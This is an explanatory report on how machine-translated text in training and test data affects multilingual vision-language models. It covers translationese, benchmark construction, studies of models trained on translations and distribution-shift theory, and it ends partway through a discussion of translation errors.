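# Translation artifacts in training data and the transfer of vision-language models across languages

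## Vision-language models, languages and the use of machine translation

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together. It can answer a question about a photograph, and some models can also describe a photograph without any accompanying text. People use these models to search picture collections with a typed phrase, or to describe images to users who cannot see them. Most of their training text is in English. To make them work in languages such as Korean or Swahili, developers usually machine-translate either the training text or the user's question. As a result, much of the text the models process was not written by a speaker of the language it is in.

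A vision-language model represents both pictures and words as vectors (lists of numbers). An image encoder produces one vector for each patch of the picture or for each object that a detector finds in it. The text side converts the words into vectors, and further layers relate the two sets. Training usually has two stages. Pretraining uses many captioned images and a general exercise, such as predicting a hidden word from the picture and the rest of the caption. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task with correct answers.

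*Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) reviews 33 multilingual models. The early ones are mostly encoders with 100 to 400 million parameters, suited to tasks with a fixed list of answers. Many recent ones are large language models with an image encoder attached, and they generate free text. In both designs, the text component has typically been trained on text in dozens of languages before developers connect it to images, which is why training on an English task can carry over to other languages.

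### The tasks

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduced a large English data set for this task, with questions such as "Is the bowl to the right of the green apple?" *xGQA* (Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues, 2021) extended part of GQA to seven more languages. The xGQA models pick from 1,853 possible answers, which are in English whatever the language of the question.

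In other tests, the model judges whether a sentence fits an image. In visual language inference, it must decide whether the sentence follows from the image, contradicts it, or does neither. In visual reasoning, the sentence describes a pair of photographs and is either true or false. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) gives a Swahili example that is false for its pair: one picture contains several people wearing handkerchiefs, and the other has a handkerchief without people. Random guessing gets about a third of the inference items and half of the reasoning items right, so scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

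In image-text retrieval, a model searches a collection by scoring how well each caption matches each image. Performance is usually measured by how often the right image ranks first for a given caption, or the right caption for a given image. In captioning, text is the output rather than an input, and the model writes a description of the image. Since many descriptions of one image are acceptable, evaluators commonly count how many words or characters the model's caption shares with captions that people wrote. The score therefore depends directly on the wording of those reference captions, which is not the case when the model only has to choose a label.

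### Why translation fills the gap

The shortage of training data outside English is greatest in question answering. *IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which combines five multilingual test sets into one benchmark, lists 943,000 English training questions on 72,000 images. Each of the other languages in xGQA has at most 1,490 training questions on 48 images.

Captions are easier to obtain, but the standard collections also cover few languages. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports that Flickr30K had captions in fewer than eight languages, MS-COCO in fewer than four, and Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million images, in English alone. Paying people to write captions is expensive, and the work must be paid for again in each language. Collecting captions from web pages costs less per caption but requires elaborate filtering rules, which had worked only for English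 collections. Srinivasan and colleagues instead extracted 37.6 million image-text examples in 108 languages from Wikipedia.

Larger multilingual web collections exist, but they have not ended the shortage, because web captions do not provide questions with checked answers or conversations about pictures. In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) still describe high-quality multilingual image-text data as scarce, and call the translation of English data "the most viable alternative". They ran a set of carefully written English captions through a translation model, used a second program to estimate the quality of each translation, and kept those that scored above 0.85. This kind of filter targets errors that change, drop or add meaning, so a faithful translation can pass it and still read like a translation.

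Training vision-language models on machine-translated data is an old practice by the field's standards. In 2021, the developers of UC2 trained it on the English Conceptual Captions dataset and machine translations of it into five other languages. The developers of mBLIP later used machine-translated training data in 95 languages. Translation is also common in testing. Manea and Libovický classify roughly two-thirds of the 23 multilingual benchmarks in their survey as translation-based.

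### One question by three routes

Text origin means whether a text was written in its own language, translated by a person or translated by a machine. Original text is text that is not a translation. The question about the bowl and the apple is therefore original text, although no person composed it. Hudson and Manning generated GQA's questions with a program that they call a question engine. It takes annotations of the objects in each image, their properties and their relations, and inserts them into 524 sentence patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of these patterns by hand and derived 274 from questions in an earlier data set. They say that the resulting questions are less natural than those in comparable collections. Pfeiffer and colleagues, whose xGQA inherits the questions, add that they average 8.5 words and may not reflect the range of natural language.

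Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions in German and has GQA to train on. For simplicity, assume the same question is a training example in English and a test question in German, such as *Befindet sich die Schüssel rechts vom grünen Apfel?* A human translator wrote the German version. Pfeiffer and colleagues hired university students to translate into their native languages, and a second native speaker spot-checked the work.

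In zero-shot transfer, the developer fine-tunes the model on the English question as the question engine generated it from a template, then gives the model the German question written by a human translator. This method uses no machine translation. It needs a multilingual model because transfer depends on how similar the model's internal representations of German and English became during pretraining.

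In translate-train, the developer machine-translates the English training questions into another language, such as German, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The images and answers stay the same. The model is therefore trained on machine-translated German but used on German written by people. Nothing needs translating once the model is running, but the developer has to translate the whole training set for every language. Developers often train a separate model for each language, though a single model can also train on many translated languages at once.

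In translate-test, the developer fine-tunes the model on the engine's original English, and a translation system turns each German question into English before it reaches the model. The model therefore receives machine-translated text in use but not in training. One English-only model can serve every language that the translation system covers, but the system must translate the answer back if the user wants it in German. Bugliarello and colleagues translated their test sets into English with Google Translate and released the translations so that other researchers could test this approach on the same text.

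The German questions in xGQA are human translations, whereas a German speaker asking about a real picture would write the question in German from the start. Testing on translations can hide some of the problems a model would have with original German.

### Round-trip translation

Comparing the three routes does little to isolate the effect of text origin, because the language, the translation quality and the model's command of German also change. Round-trip translation keeps the language fixed by machine-translating the English question into another language, the pivot, and then back into English. The bowl question might become "Is the bowl on the right side of the green apple?" The picture and the answer stay the same, but the question is now machine-translated text.

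*Translation Deserves Better* (2024), a study of visual question answering, translates GQA's training questions and the English test questions into German and back with NLLB, a translation model that covers 200 languages. The researchers could then fine-tune one copy of a model on the original engine-generated questions and another on the round-trip translations. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference between the copies must come from the wording of the questions.

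An effect that comes from the text could still reflect changes in meaning as well as wording, because translating twice gives two chances for error in some questions. The study also labels the untranslated GQA questions "human", although the question engine produced most of their wording. The comparison is therefore between template English and machine-translated English, and it does not show how far the result holds for questions that people make up while looking at a picture.

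The training and test questions also differ in how they were machine-translated. The round-trip training questions were translated into German and back into English with NLLB, while the translate-test questions were translated into English from seven languages with Google Translate. The two systems may leave different artifacts in their English output.

### The main test sets

*MaXM* (Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues, 2023) is another question-answering set, in which answers must be in the language of the question. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains multiple-choice questions that draw on local knowledge about dishes, landmarks or public figures, each with four possible answers.

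| Test set | Task | Languages | Size | Text origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGQA | Visual question answering, answers in English | English, Bengali, German, Indonesian, Korean, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian | 12,578 questions per language on 398 images | English from templates; the rest human translation |
| XVNLI | Does the sentence follow from the image, contradict it, or neither? | English, Arabic, French, Russian, Spanish | About 1,100 items per language on 357 images | English original; the rest human translation |
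| MaRVL | Is the sentence true of two images? | Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish | 5,670 items from 1,411 sentences and 4,914 images | Original text by native speakers |
| xFlickr&CO | Image-text retrieval | English, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish, Turkish | 2,000 images, one caption per language | Original text, except Japanese (translation from English) |
| WIT (IGLUE selection) | Image-text retrieval | English, Arabic, Bulgarian, Danish, Estonian, Greek, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish, Vietnamese | About 9,600 captions in all | Wikipedia captions, original and translated, without labels |
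| MaXM | Visual question answering, answers in the question's language | English, French, Hebrew, Hindi, Mandarin, Romanian, Thai | 2,142 questions in all | Model-generated questions, machine translation outside English, human editing |
| CVQA | Visual question answering, multiple choice | 31 languages, each with an English version | 10,374 questions on 5,239 images | Local language original; English human translation |

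Papers report two different sizes for xGQA. Pfeiffer and colleagues translated all 12,578 questions and then set aside 98 images for training and development, leaving 9,666 questions on 300 images for testing. Later work such as *Centurio* (2025) reports the smaller figure.

XVNLI takes its foreign-language sentences from *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017), for which human experts translated 1,332 English sentence pairs and checked that the original labels still held. Bugliarello and colleagues then matched the sentences to the photographs behind them. For xFlickr&CO they deliberately avoided translation. They asked annotators in six languages to describe each image afresh, because sight of an English caption might bias the description. (For half of the German captions they drew on an existing collection, also written independently of the English.)

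MaRVL goes further from English than any of these. Native speakers chose the concepts and photographs, and professional translators working in their own language wrote each sentence to be true of two image pairs and false of two others. Models tested on MaRVL are usually trained on the English NLVR2, which has 107,292 examples according to *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024). The NLVR2 images came from searches based on an English word hierarchy. Moving from NLVR2 to MaRVL therefore changes the pictures and concepts as well as the language, so a drop in a model's score is not by itself evidence about text origin.

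MaXM was built in the most complicated way. For example, one of its Chinese captions describes Japanese ramen with tomato. A machine translated the caption into English, a question-writing model turned it into a question asking for the name of the dish with tomato in it, and a machine translated that question back into Chinese. Native speakers then kept, rewrote or discarded the questions. In the samples that Changpinyo and colleagues report, the raters passed between 47 percent (Thai) and 67 percent (Hindi) as correct without changes, so much of the wording outside English is still machine-translated. CVQA reverses the usual direction of translation, because its annotators wrote the questions in the local language and then translated them into English by hand.

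Across these sets and the three transfer methods, a model may train on English generated from templates and then receive machine-translated English, or train on machine-translated German and then receive German written by people. Does this difference in origin affect the model's answers, even if every translation is correct and the picture and the right answer stay the same?

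## How machine-translated text differs from text written by people

Whether a text was translated can affect a model's answers only if translation leaves traces in the text. Martin Gellerstam introduced the term translationese for such traces in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. The term covers the systematic features that distinguish translated text from original text in the same language. Professional translators produce these features too, so the term does not imply bad translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) cites a finding that human translations resemble the language of non-native speakers more than that of native speakers.

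Scholars have explained these features in two ways. Mona Baker argued in 1993 that translating tends to make text simpler, more explicit and more conventional than original writing, whatever the source language. Gideon Toury, in 1995, emphasized the source language, whose patterns carry over into the translation. English translated from Finnish and English translated from French should differ from original English in the same way under Baker's account, but should also differ from each other under Toury's.

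### Four tendencies in translated text

Simplification is the use of plainer words and sentences than a native writer would choose. "The toddler clambers onto the sofa" might come out of translation as "The small child climbs onto the sofa." Explicitation means spelling out what the source left implied: "He missed the bus and walked" becomes "The man missed the bus and therefore walked." Normalization replaces unusual wording with a stock phrase, so that rain that "gossiped on the roof" in the source merely "pattered" on it in the translation. (These three examples are invented.)

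Interference occurs when a translation carries over patterns from the source language. In an example from *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a large language model translated the German phrase *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* word for word as "gain more quality of life". The more natural English is "improve the quality of life".

These tendencies can have opposite effects. Normalization makes a text more typical of its language, while interference makes it less typical. Simplification can shorten a sentence, and explicitation can lengthen it. Translations therefore don't all vary along a single scale of "translatedness", and a measure that detects one tendency may miss another.

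### What machine translation adds

Machine translation has the same tendencies and some of its own. A translation system normally outputs the wording it scores as most probable. If two renderings are equally good but one is slightly more common, a person will sometimes use each, while the system may always pick the more common one. Over millions of sentences, rarer words become less frequent. Kunz cites work by Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2021) that found this loss in both vocabulary and word forms. For example, English "you" can be *du*, *ihr* or *Sie* in German, each with its own verb ending. If a system nearly always chooses *Sie*, the other endings hardly occur in its translations.

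Machine translations also have less varied sentence structure than human translations, according to two 2024 studies that Kunz cites. Older systems in particular tended to keep the word order of the source, and newer ones sometimes still do. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a German sentence opens with the phrase for "in great heat", and the model's English also puts "at high temperatures" near the front, while a more natural version moves the phrase to the end. The expert translators who annotated translations for the study flagged unnatural sentence structure about twice as often as overly literal phrases in Chinese, and about five times as often in English.

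### Two measures of vocabulary

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) rather than grammatical words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Both are easy to calculate by hand for a short text, such as the invented caption "A weary cyclist rests against a crumbling wall, sipping water." Round-trip translation might return "A tired cyclist is leaning against a wall that is crumbling and is drinking water." The table shows this pair alongside the question about the bowl and the apple from the previous section.

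| Text | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Content words | Lexical density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, original | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Caption, round trip | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Question, original | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Question, round trip | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.45 |

The caption keeps its seven content words but gains grammatical ones, including three uses of "is", so both measures fall. For the question, both measures rise slightly because translation added the word "side". A single sentence shows very little, so researchers compute these measures over large collections. The collections must also be equal in size, because common words recur more as a text gets longer, which lowers the type-token ratio whatever the text's origin.

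Lexical density is the less dependable of the two. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, cite research on Spanish in which translated texts had a lower type-token ratio, shorter sentences and a smaller share of grammatical words. A smaller share of grammatical words means higher lexical density, whereas lexical density fell in the cyclist example.

Even the type-token ratio is a fairly weak clue. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) list how accurately single features identified translated text in a 2015 study by Volansky and colleagues. Accuracy was 72 percent using the type-token ratio alone and 65 percent using average sentence length. It rose to 96 percent using the frequencies of individual grammatical words, and 98 percent using sequences of three parts of speech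 (such as article, adjective, noun). Most of the evidence of translation is in the grammar, so restoring only a varied vocabulary would leave most of it in place.

### Detecting translation and its source language

In *A new approach to the study of translationese*, Baroni and Bernardini (2006) trained a classifier to label Italian articles about geopolitics as translated or original. It labeled 86.7 percent of them correctly. It found 83.3 percent of the translations, and 89.3 percent of the articles it labeled as translated were translations. Ten people, five of them professional translators, did much worse on average at the same task. The classifier seems to have relied on how often grammatical words such as personal pronouns occurred, which people do not count while they read.

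Koppel and Ordan took more care to exclude subject matter. Articles translated from French may mention Paris more often, and a classifier could use that without learning anything about translation. Koppel and Ordan therefore described each text only by how often it used each of 300 function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "therefore"). They used speeches from the European Parliament, some given in English and others translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and cut them into chunks of about 2,000 words. Their classifier distinguished translated chunks from original ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. A second classifier, given only translations, identified which of the five languages a chunk was translated from with 92.7 percent accuracy.

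They then tested Baker's account against Toury's by training a classifier on translations from one language and trying it on translations from another. If translationese were the same for every source language, accuracy would stay close to 100 percent. If it depended entirely on the source language, accuracy would drop to about 50 percent, the level of guessing. Accuracy was between 84.5 and 91.5 percent within the Romance languages (French, Italian and Spanish), but mostly around 60 percent when one of the two languages was Finnish. The word "me" helps to explain the drop. It made up 3 of every 10,000 words in translations from Finnish, 15 in original English and 20 in translations from German. A classifier trained on translations from Finnish therefore treats frequent use of "me" as a sign of original English, which is wrong for translations from German.

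Some markers did hold across languages. When Koppel and Ordan kept only the twenty words that best marked translated or original English in general, accuracy with Finnish rose above 80 percent. "The" was about 12 percent more frequent in the translated speeches than in the original ones, "therefore" was nearly twice as frequent, and "he" was less than half as frequent. The differences in "the" and "he" could be explicitation, with translators writing "the man" for "he", though Koppel and Ordan allow that simplification could also be responsible. Both accounts of translationese are therefore partly right, since each source language leaves its own pattern in English (a "dialect" of translationese, in the paper's title) but the patterns overlap.

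High accuracy on one kind of text does not carry over well to others. Koppel and Ordan also used newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. A classifier trained on the speeches classified 64.8 percent of the newspaper chunks correctly, and one trained on the newspapers classified 58.8 percent of the speeches correctly. Training on both together brought accuracy back to 90.5 percent. Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. These chunks have about 2,000 words, whereas a classifier that scores translated visual questions one at a time has fewer than ten words to work with.

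### Translation by large language models

The translations in Koppel and Ordan's study predate large language models. These models are trained on enormous amounts of original text, so one might expect them to translate more naturally than earlier systems, and research from 2023 found their translations less literal.

Li and colleagues checked how much unnatural wording remains in machine translations. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and two sizes of ALMA, a language model specialized for translation, to translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three expert translators marked all translationese, meaning passages that read like a translation, and marked mistranslations and omissions separately. A document counted as significantly affected if translationese took up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45.0 percent of the Chinese translations and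 51.1 percent of the English ones were significantly affected. The Chinese figures ranged from 36.0 percent for the larger ALMA to 76.0 percent for Mistral-7B.

Instructing GPT-4 to write naturally did not reliably reduce translationese, and in one comparison the share of affected translations rose from 50 to 53 percent. Asking it to polish its own finished translation worked much better, cutting the share from 43 to 25 percent. The model can evidently write more naturally but often does not when the task is called translation. Li and colleagues attribute this to the examples from which language models learn to translate. They sampled ALMA's training set and found that translationese made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4 percent of the English-Chinese examples and 34.2 percent of the German-English ones.

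A translation can also read naturally and still have the word frequencies of a translation. Valentini and colleagues measured this in 2026 by training classifiers on original text and human translations, then applying them to translations by two large language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In German, Spanish and Greek, the classifiers labeled 92 to 100 percent of the models' output as translated, although their training data included no machine translation.

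The result was weaker on a stricter data set, in which the original speeches came from confirmed native speakers. The German classifier's accuracy on human text was about 97 percent, but it labeled only 76.0 percent of Gemini's translations and 60.6 percent of Llama's as translated, so some German translations now pass as original. In Spanish, both shares were close to 90 percent, about the same as the classifier's general accuracy, so there is no sign that the gap between translated and original text is narrowing. Both models are several generations old by late 2026, and current models may leave fewer traces. But many of the experiments on images and text used Google Translate or NLLB, and the training sets built with those systems are still in use.

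Valentini and colleagues also had the two models write directly in German instead of translating. The classifier still labeled 60.2 percent of Gemini's passages and 37.6 percent of Llama's as translated, although a native speaker who judged a small sample of single sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. The models avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), a relatively rare word that marks translated German, but used the very common *auch* ("also") about as often as translators do. The cause is unclear, but the models may process German partly through English, or they may have learned from web pages that were themselves translations. The classifier for English also labeled some of the models' English text as translated, so it may partly be detecting the style of language models in general. For developers of multilingual systems, having a model write training text directly in German does not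 guarantee text like that of a German speaker.

### Language models trained on translated English

A classifier can detect differences that have no effect on a model trained on the text. Kunz tested for such an effect by training small language models, with 125 million parameters, on English text machine-translated from 24 languages, ranging from Swedish and Czech to Tamil, Zulu and Northern Sámi. The text came from FineTranslations, a collection of web pages that the language model Gemma 3 27B translated into English. For each language, Kunz trained one model on 100 megabytes of text and another on a gigabyte, or on all the available text for the five languages that had less than a gigabyte. The baseline was a model trained on the same amount of web text originally written in English.

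Developers usually translate out of English, but Kunz translated into it because English has the best test sets. Translation into English also tends to be better than translation into smaller languages, so Kunz regards the results as close to a best case for translated training text.

Every translated corpus had a less varied vocabulary and less varied two-word sequences than the original English. In the 100-megabyte samples, the type-token ratio (different words as a share of all words) was 4.77 percent for the original English and between 1.98 percent (from Kinyarwanda) and 3.58 percent (from Javanese) for the translations. The original sample contained about 836,000 different words, and the most varied translation contained about 611,000.

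Kunz first measured how well the models predicted original English, using perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Perplexity is sensitive to wording. In Li and colleagues' examples, "gain more quality of life" has a perplexity of 620.5, while "improve the quality of life" has one of 27.6. These figures show how poorly a model trained largely on ordinary text predicts translationese. Kunz tests the reverse, how well a model trained on translationese predicts ordinary text.

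No model trained on translations matched the baseline on any of the four collections of test text. The table gives results for some of the models trained on a full gigabyte. (The type-token ratios are those of the 100-megabyte samples.)

| Training text | Type-token ratio | Perplexity on news | Perplexity on web text | Grammar test, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 4.77% | 11.75 | 15.25 | 75.44 |
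| Translated from Swedish | 2.88% | 14.21 | 20.96 | 74.37 |
| Translated from Tamil | 3.11% | 14.09 | 25.19 | 73.49 |
| Translated from Urdu | 2.43% | 13.28 | 25.08 | 73.14 |
| Translated from Ukrainian | 3.54% | 15.22 | 25.95 | 71.48 |
| Translated from Javanese | 3.58% | 15.40 | 24.68 | 68.95 |

The perplexity gap on web text overstates the effect because the baseline model was trained on text from the same web collection as the test. The gap on news text, which doesn't have this problem, is smaller. Training on more text lowered every model's perplexity but did not close the gap.

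The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the lower perplexity, so guessing scores 50 percent. With 100 megabytes of training text, the models learned little grammar, and the text's origin made almost no difference. The baseline scored 66 or 67 percent (Kunz gives two slightly different figures), and the other models scored between 63.3 and 67.7 percent. With a gigabyte, the baseline scored about 75 percent, and every model trained on translations scored lower, by about one point for Swedish and six and a half for Javanese.

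Kunz then tested which properties of the languages and corpora correlated with better results, on a scale from −1 to +1. Among the smaller models, a richer vocabulary in the training text was associated with lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.56 on the three collections of Wikimedia text, which include the news). The larger models showed no such relation. The source language's similarity to English in sentence structure was unrelated to grammar scores at 100 megabytes but strongly related at a gigabyte, with a correlation of +0.61 for the whole test and +0.74 for agreement between subject and verb. A model trained on translations from Swedish, whose grammar is close to that of English, learned English grammar best. Translations from Javanese had the most varied vocabulary, but the model trained on them had the worst grammar score among the full-size corpora, which is another reason not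 to rely on the type-token ratio alone.

Translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity. Kunz scored how closely Gemma's translations from each language matched reference translations. This score correlated with perplexity at −0.80 to −0.86 but had almost no relation to the grammar results. Models trained on text from better translation systems should therefore predict ordinary English better, but on this evidence, better translation would not necessarily remove the grammatical patterns that come from the source language.

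The translations also differed by source language, as Koppel and Ordan had found for human translators. When Kunz tested each model on translations from the other languages, perplexity tended to be lower if the two source languages had similar grammar. The correlation was weak, around −0.25, but appeared at both training sizes. Traces of the source language therefore remained in both Gemma's translations and the new models trained on them.

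Kunz cannot attribute all of this to translationese, because the corpora also differ in content. Web pages by Tamil speakers cover different topics from pages by English speakers, even after translation. For example, the sample translated from Telugu contained 45,654 names of people, while an equally large sample of original English contained 24,694. A model trained on different topics will predict English web pages less well even if every sentence in its training data is idiomatic. Topic differences should affect the grammar test less, since knowledge of topics hardly helps with subject-verb agreement, and the loss on that test was modest. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Kunz leaves open whether larger ones would be more robust to translationese or would amplify it.

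Larger models have shown a preference for translated-sounding text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) tests whether language models favor translated-sounding Swedish over idiomatic alternatives. It reports that more surrounding text makes a model less biased toward the translated-sounding version. A question about a picture usually comes with very little surrounding text.

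### Where translated training text helps

Kunz's experiment compared translated text with an equal amount of original text. Most languages do not have that much original text, so developers have to choose between translated text and very little text. Kunz cites experiments by Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) that cover both situations. Adding text translated from English improved models for Indian languages. But in a control experiment, models trained on text translated into English judged grammar less well than models trained on original English.

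A group led from University College London has pretrained language models on machine-translated text on a large scale. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, translated 64 billion tokens of educational English web text into French, German and Spanish. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, extended this to nine languages and 1.7 trillion tokens and called the dataset TransWebEdu. They deliberately used a small NLLB model that translates one sentence at a time. Their 1.3-billion-parameter language model averaged 43.83 percent on non-English reasoning and comprehension tests, while Google's Gemma, which is twice the size, averaged 43.84 percent.

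The benefit was greatest in languages with the least native text. In Swahili the model scored 44.44 percent, against 40.60 for the best competitor, and in Welsh it scored 38.69, against 37.07 for a larger model built for Welsh and other languages of Britain. In a separate comparison on four languages, replacing NLLB's translations with those of a general-purpose language model changed the average by only half a point.

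On tests of French grammar and vocabulary, however, the TransWebEdu model averaged 65.13 percent, below every other multilingual model in the comparison, the weakest of which reached 72.27. Wang and colleagues then continued its training on a mixture that included about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text in ten languages, less than 3 percent of the total. The French average rose to 74.79 percent, and the average on an Indonesian test of everyday reasoning written by native speakers rose from 48.84 to 57.61 percent. The French test sets are small, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a gain of nearly ten points is too large to explain by a few lucky answers. A model can evidently acquire much of its knowledge from translations and still need some native text to learn the language well.

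*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of this kind. It contains roughly 4.8 trillion tokens, made by translating about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. Idahl and colleagues trained models of about two billion parameters on these translations and compared them with models trained on HPLT, a collection of web text gathered in the target languages. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the HPLT models' final score after 28 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, their score was about 15 percent higher.

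This comparison suggests that good English text in translation can be more useful than whatever a developer can collect in the target language. It does not show that translated text is better than original text, because the English source documents had passed a strict quality filter, while the web text in the other languages had been selected differently. Idahl and colleagues say that better source documents may account for the whole gain. A good deal of web text in other languages is also machine-translated, so the comparison is not strictly between translated and original text.

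In their Norwegian experiments, models trained on native text were better than those trained on translated text at completing Norwegian idioms throughout training, and better at answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The quiz result partly reflects knowledge, since English web pages contain little information about Norway. The idiom result depends more directly on whether the text was translated, because translating from English seldom calls for a Norwegian idiom.

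The evidence on fluency is mixed. An automatic judge compared the models' sentence completions in five languages and rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. Human raters preferred the native-text models in five of six languages, but Idahl and colleagues had only 482 judgments, about half of them for Swedish.

Small amounts of translated text can also help when added to native text. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) had one model summarize each English training document in a sentence and another translate the summary. They then placed the translation before the English document, which enlarged the training corpora by 4 to 22 percent. Average scores rose in all five languages tested, by 8.52 points in Japanese but only 0.49 in Bengali. The comparison models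 had the same English documents and native text, so a better choice of documents cannot explain the gain. In Hindi and Bengali, adding the translated summaries separately from their documents did not have the same effect. In these languages, the summaries seem to have helped mainly by linking each language to English, while native documents still supplied the models with ordinary Hindi and Bengali.

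## When a difference in text becomes a distribution shift

A model faces a distribution shift when the data it receives in use differ statistically from its training data. In visual question answering, each example consists of an image v, a text t and an answer y. The training examples follow a joint distribution P(v, t, y), and the examples in use follow another, Q(v, t, y). Any difference between P and Q is a shift, so the important questions are which part differs and whether the difference lowers the model's accuracy.

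Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, sort shifts by the part of the input that changes. In a visual shift, the images change and the texts stay roughly the same, and in a text shift it is the other way round. A joint shift changes both, and may also change which texts go with which images. They measure the size of a shift with a divergence, a number that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. One of the two they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

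D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) × ln( P(z) / Q(z) )

The sum runs over all possible values z, such as all possible texts. Suppose, for example, that people writing English questions use "sofa" and "couch" equally often, while a translation system writes "sofa" nine times out of ten. Even if every translated question is correct, the distribution has shifted, and the divergence for this choice of word is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

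A model that treats "sofa" and "couch" as the same thing loses nothing from this shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, relate the size of a shift to its possible cost. In simplified form:

error in use ≤ error on training-type data + divergence + λ

The formula uses a version of the divergence suited to the type of model, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could reach on both kinds of data. Because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error in use, performance may drop when the divergence is large, but it doesn't have to. A small divergence doesn't guarantee success either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that if λ is large, no model of that type does well on both kinds of data.

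To produce a text shift, Oh and colleagues had GPT-4 translate English questions into languages such as German, Korean and Hindi. This changes both the language and the text's origin, so either change could cause a lower score. Round-trip translation avoids this problem.

### Text alone, or text and answer

The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

P(v, t, y) = P(v, t) × P(y | v, t)

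The first factor is the probability of each input, an image paired with text, and the second is the probability of each answer given that input. The question about the bowl and the apple has the same answer as its round-trip version for any picture, so replacing one wording with the other changes only the first factor.

The second factor changes when the same picture and the same words call for a different answer. Given a photograph of a soccer match and the question "Are they playing football?", an annotator in London would answer "yes" and one in Chicago "no". Translation can have the same effect. The German word *Uhr* covers both clocks and watches. If the only timepiece in a picture is a wristwatch, a German annotator asked whether the picture shows an *Uhr* will answer "yes". A system that translates the question as "Is there a clock?" then pairs the English text with that "yes", although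 an English-speaking annotator would have answered "no".

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in a model's average loss between these two factors. The loss can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let x be the whole input (image and text), and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the expected loss on x when answers follow the training relation and the relation in use:

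change in loss = ( E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P] ) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

E_P is an average over the training inputs, and E_Q is an average over the inputs in use. The first term is the loss due to a change in the inputs, and the second is the loss due to a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If a round-trip translation preserves the meaning of every question, the second term is zero and the first term equals the whole loss.

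The formula needs a value for R_P on inputs that may never occur in the training data. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both sets. They weight each input in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its densities in the two sets, so an input that is rare in either set counts for little. To estimate the weights, they train a classifier to predict which set an input came from. This works poorly when translated text is easy to recognize, because the two sets then have few inputs in common. Researchers then have to check the translations directly to find out whether the relation between text and answer has changed.

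A faithful translation can still change the relation between the answer and a clue that the model uses. In an invented example, 80 percent of the English training questions containing "any" have the answer "no", and a model has learned to favor "no" when it sees the word. A translation system then adds "any" to some questions and drops it from others without changing their meaning, and the share falls to 50 percent. A person reading the whole question would still give the same answer, but "any" no longer helps the model predict it. Cai and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a feature computed from the input replace the whole input. If the feature is the presence of "any", the loss in this example is attributed to a changed relation between the feature and the answer, even though the full questions and their answers still match.

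### Errors, artifacts and missing content

A translation error changes, loses or adds meaning. *Aya Vision* (Dash, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from preparing training data in 23 languages. An English question is about what kind of beverage is in the French press, and the answer is coffee. The machine translation into Chinese turns "French press" into "French media", because "press" can also mean newspapers. The answer still fits the photograph, but the question no longer makes sense.

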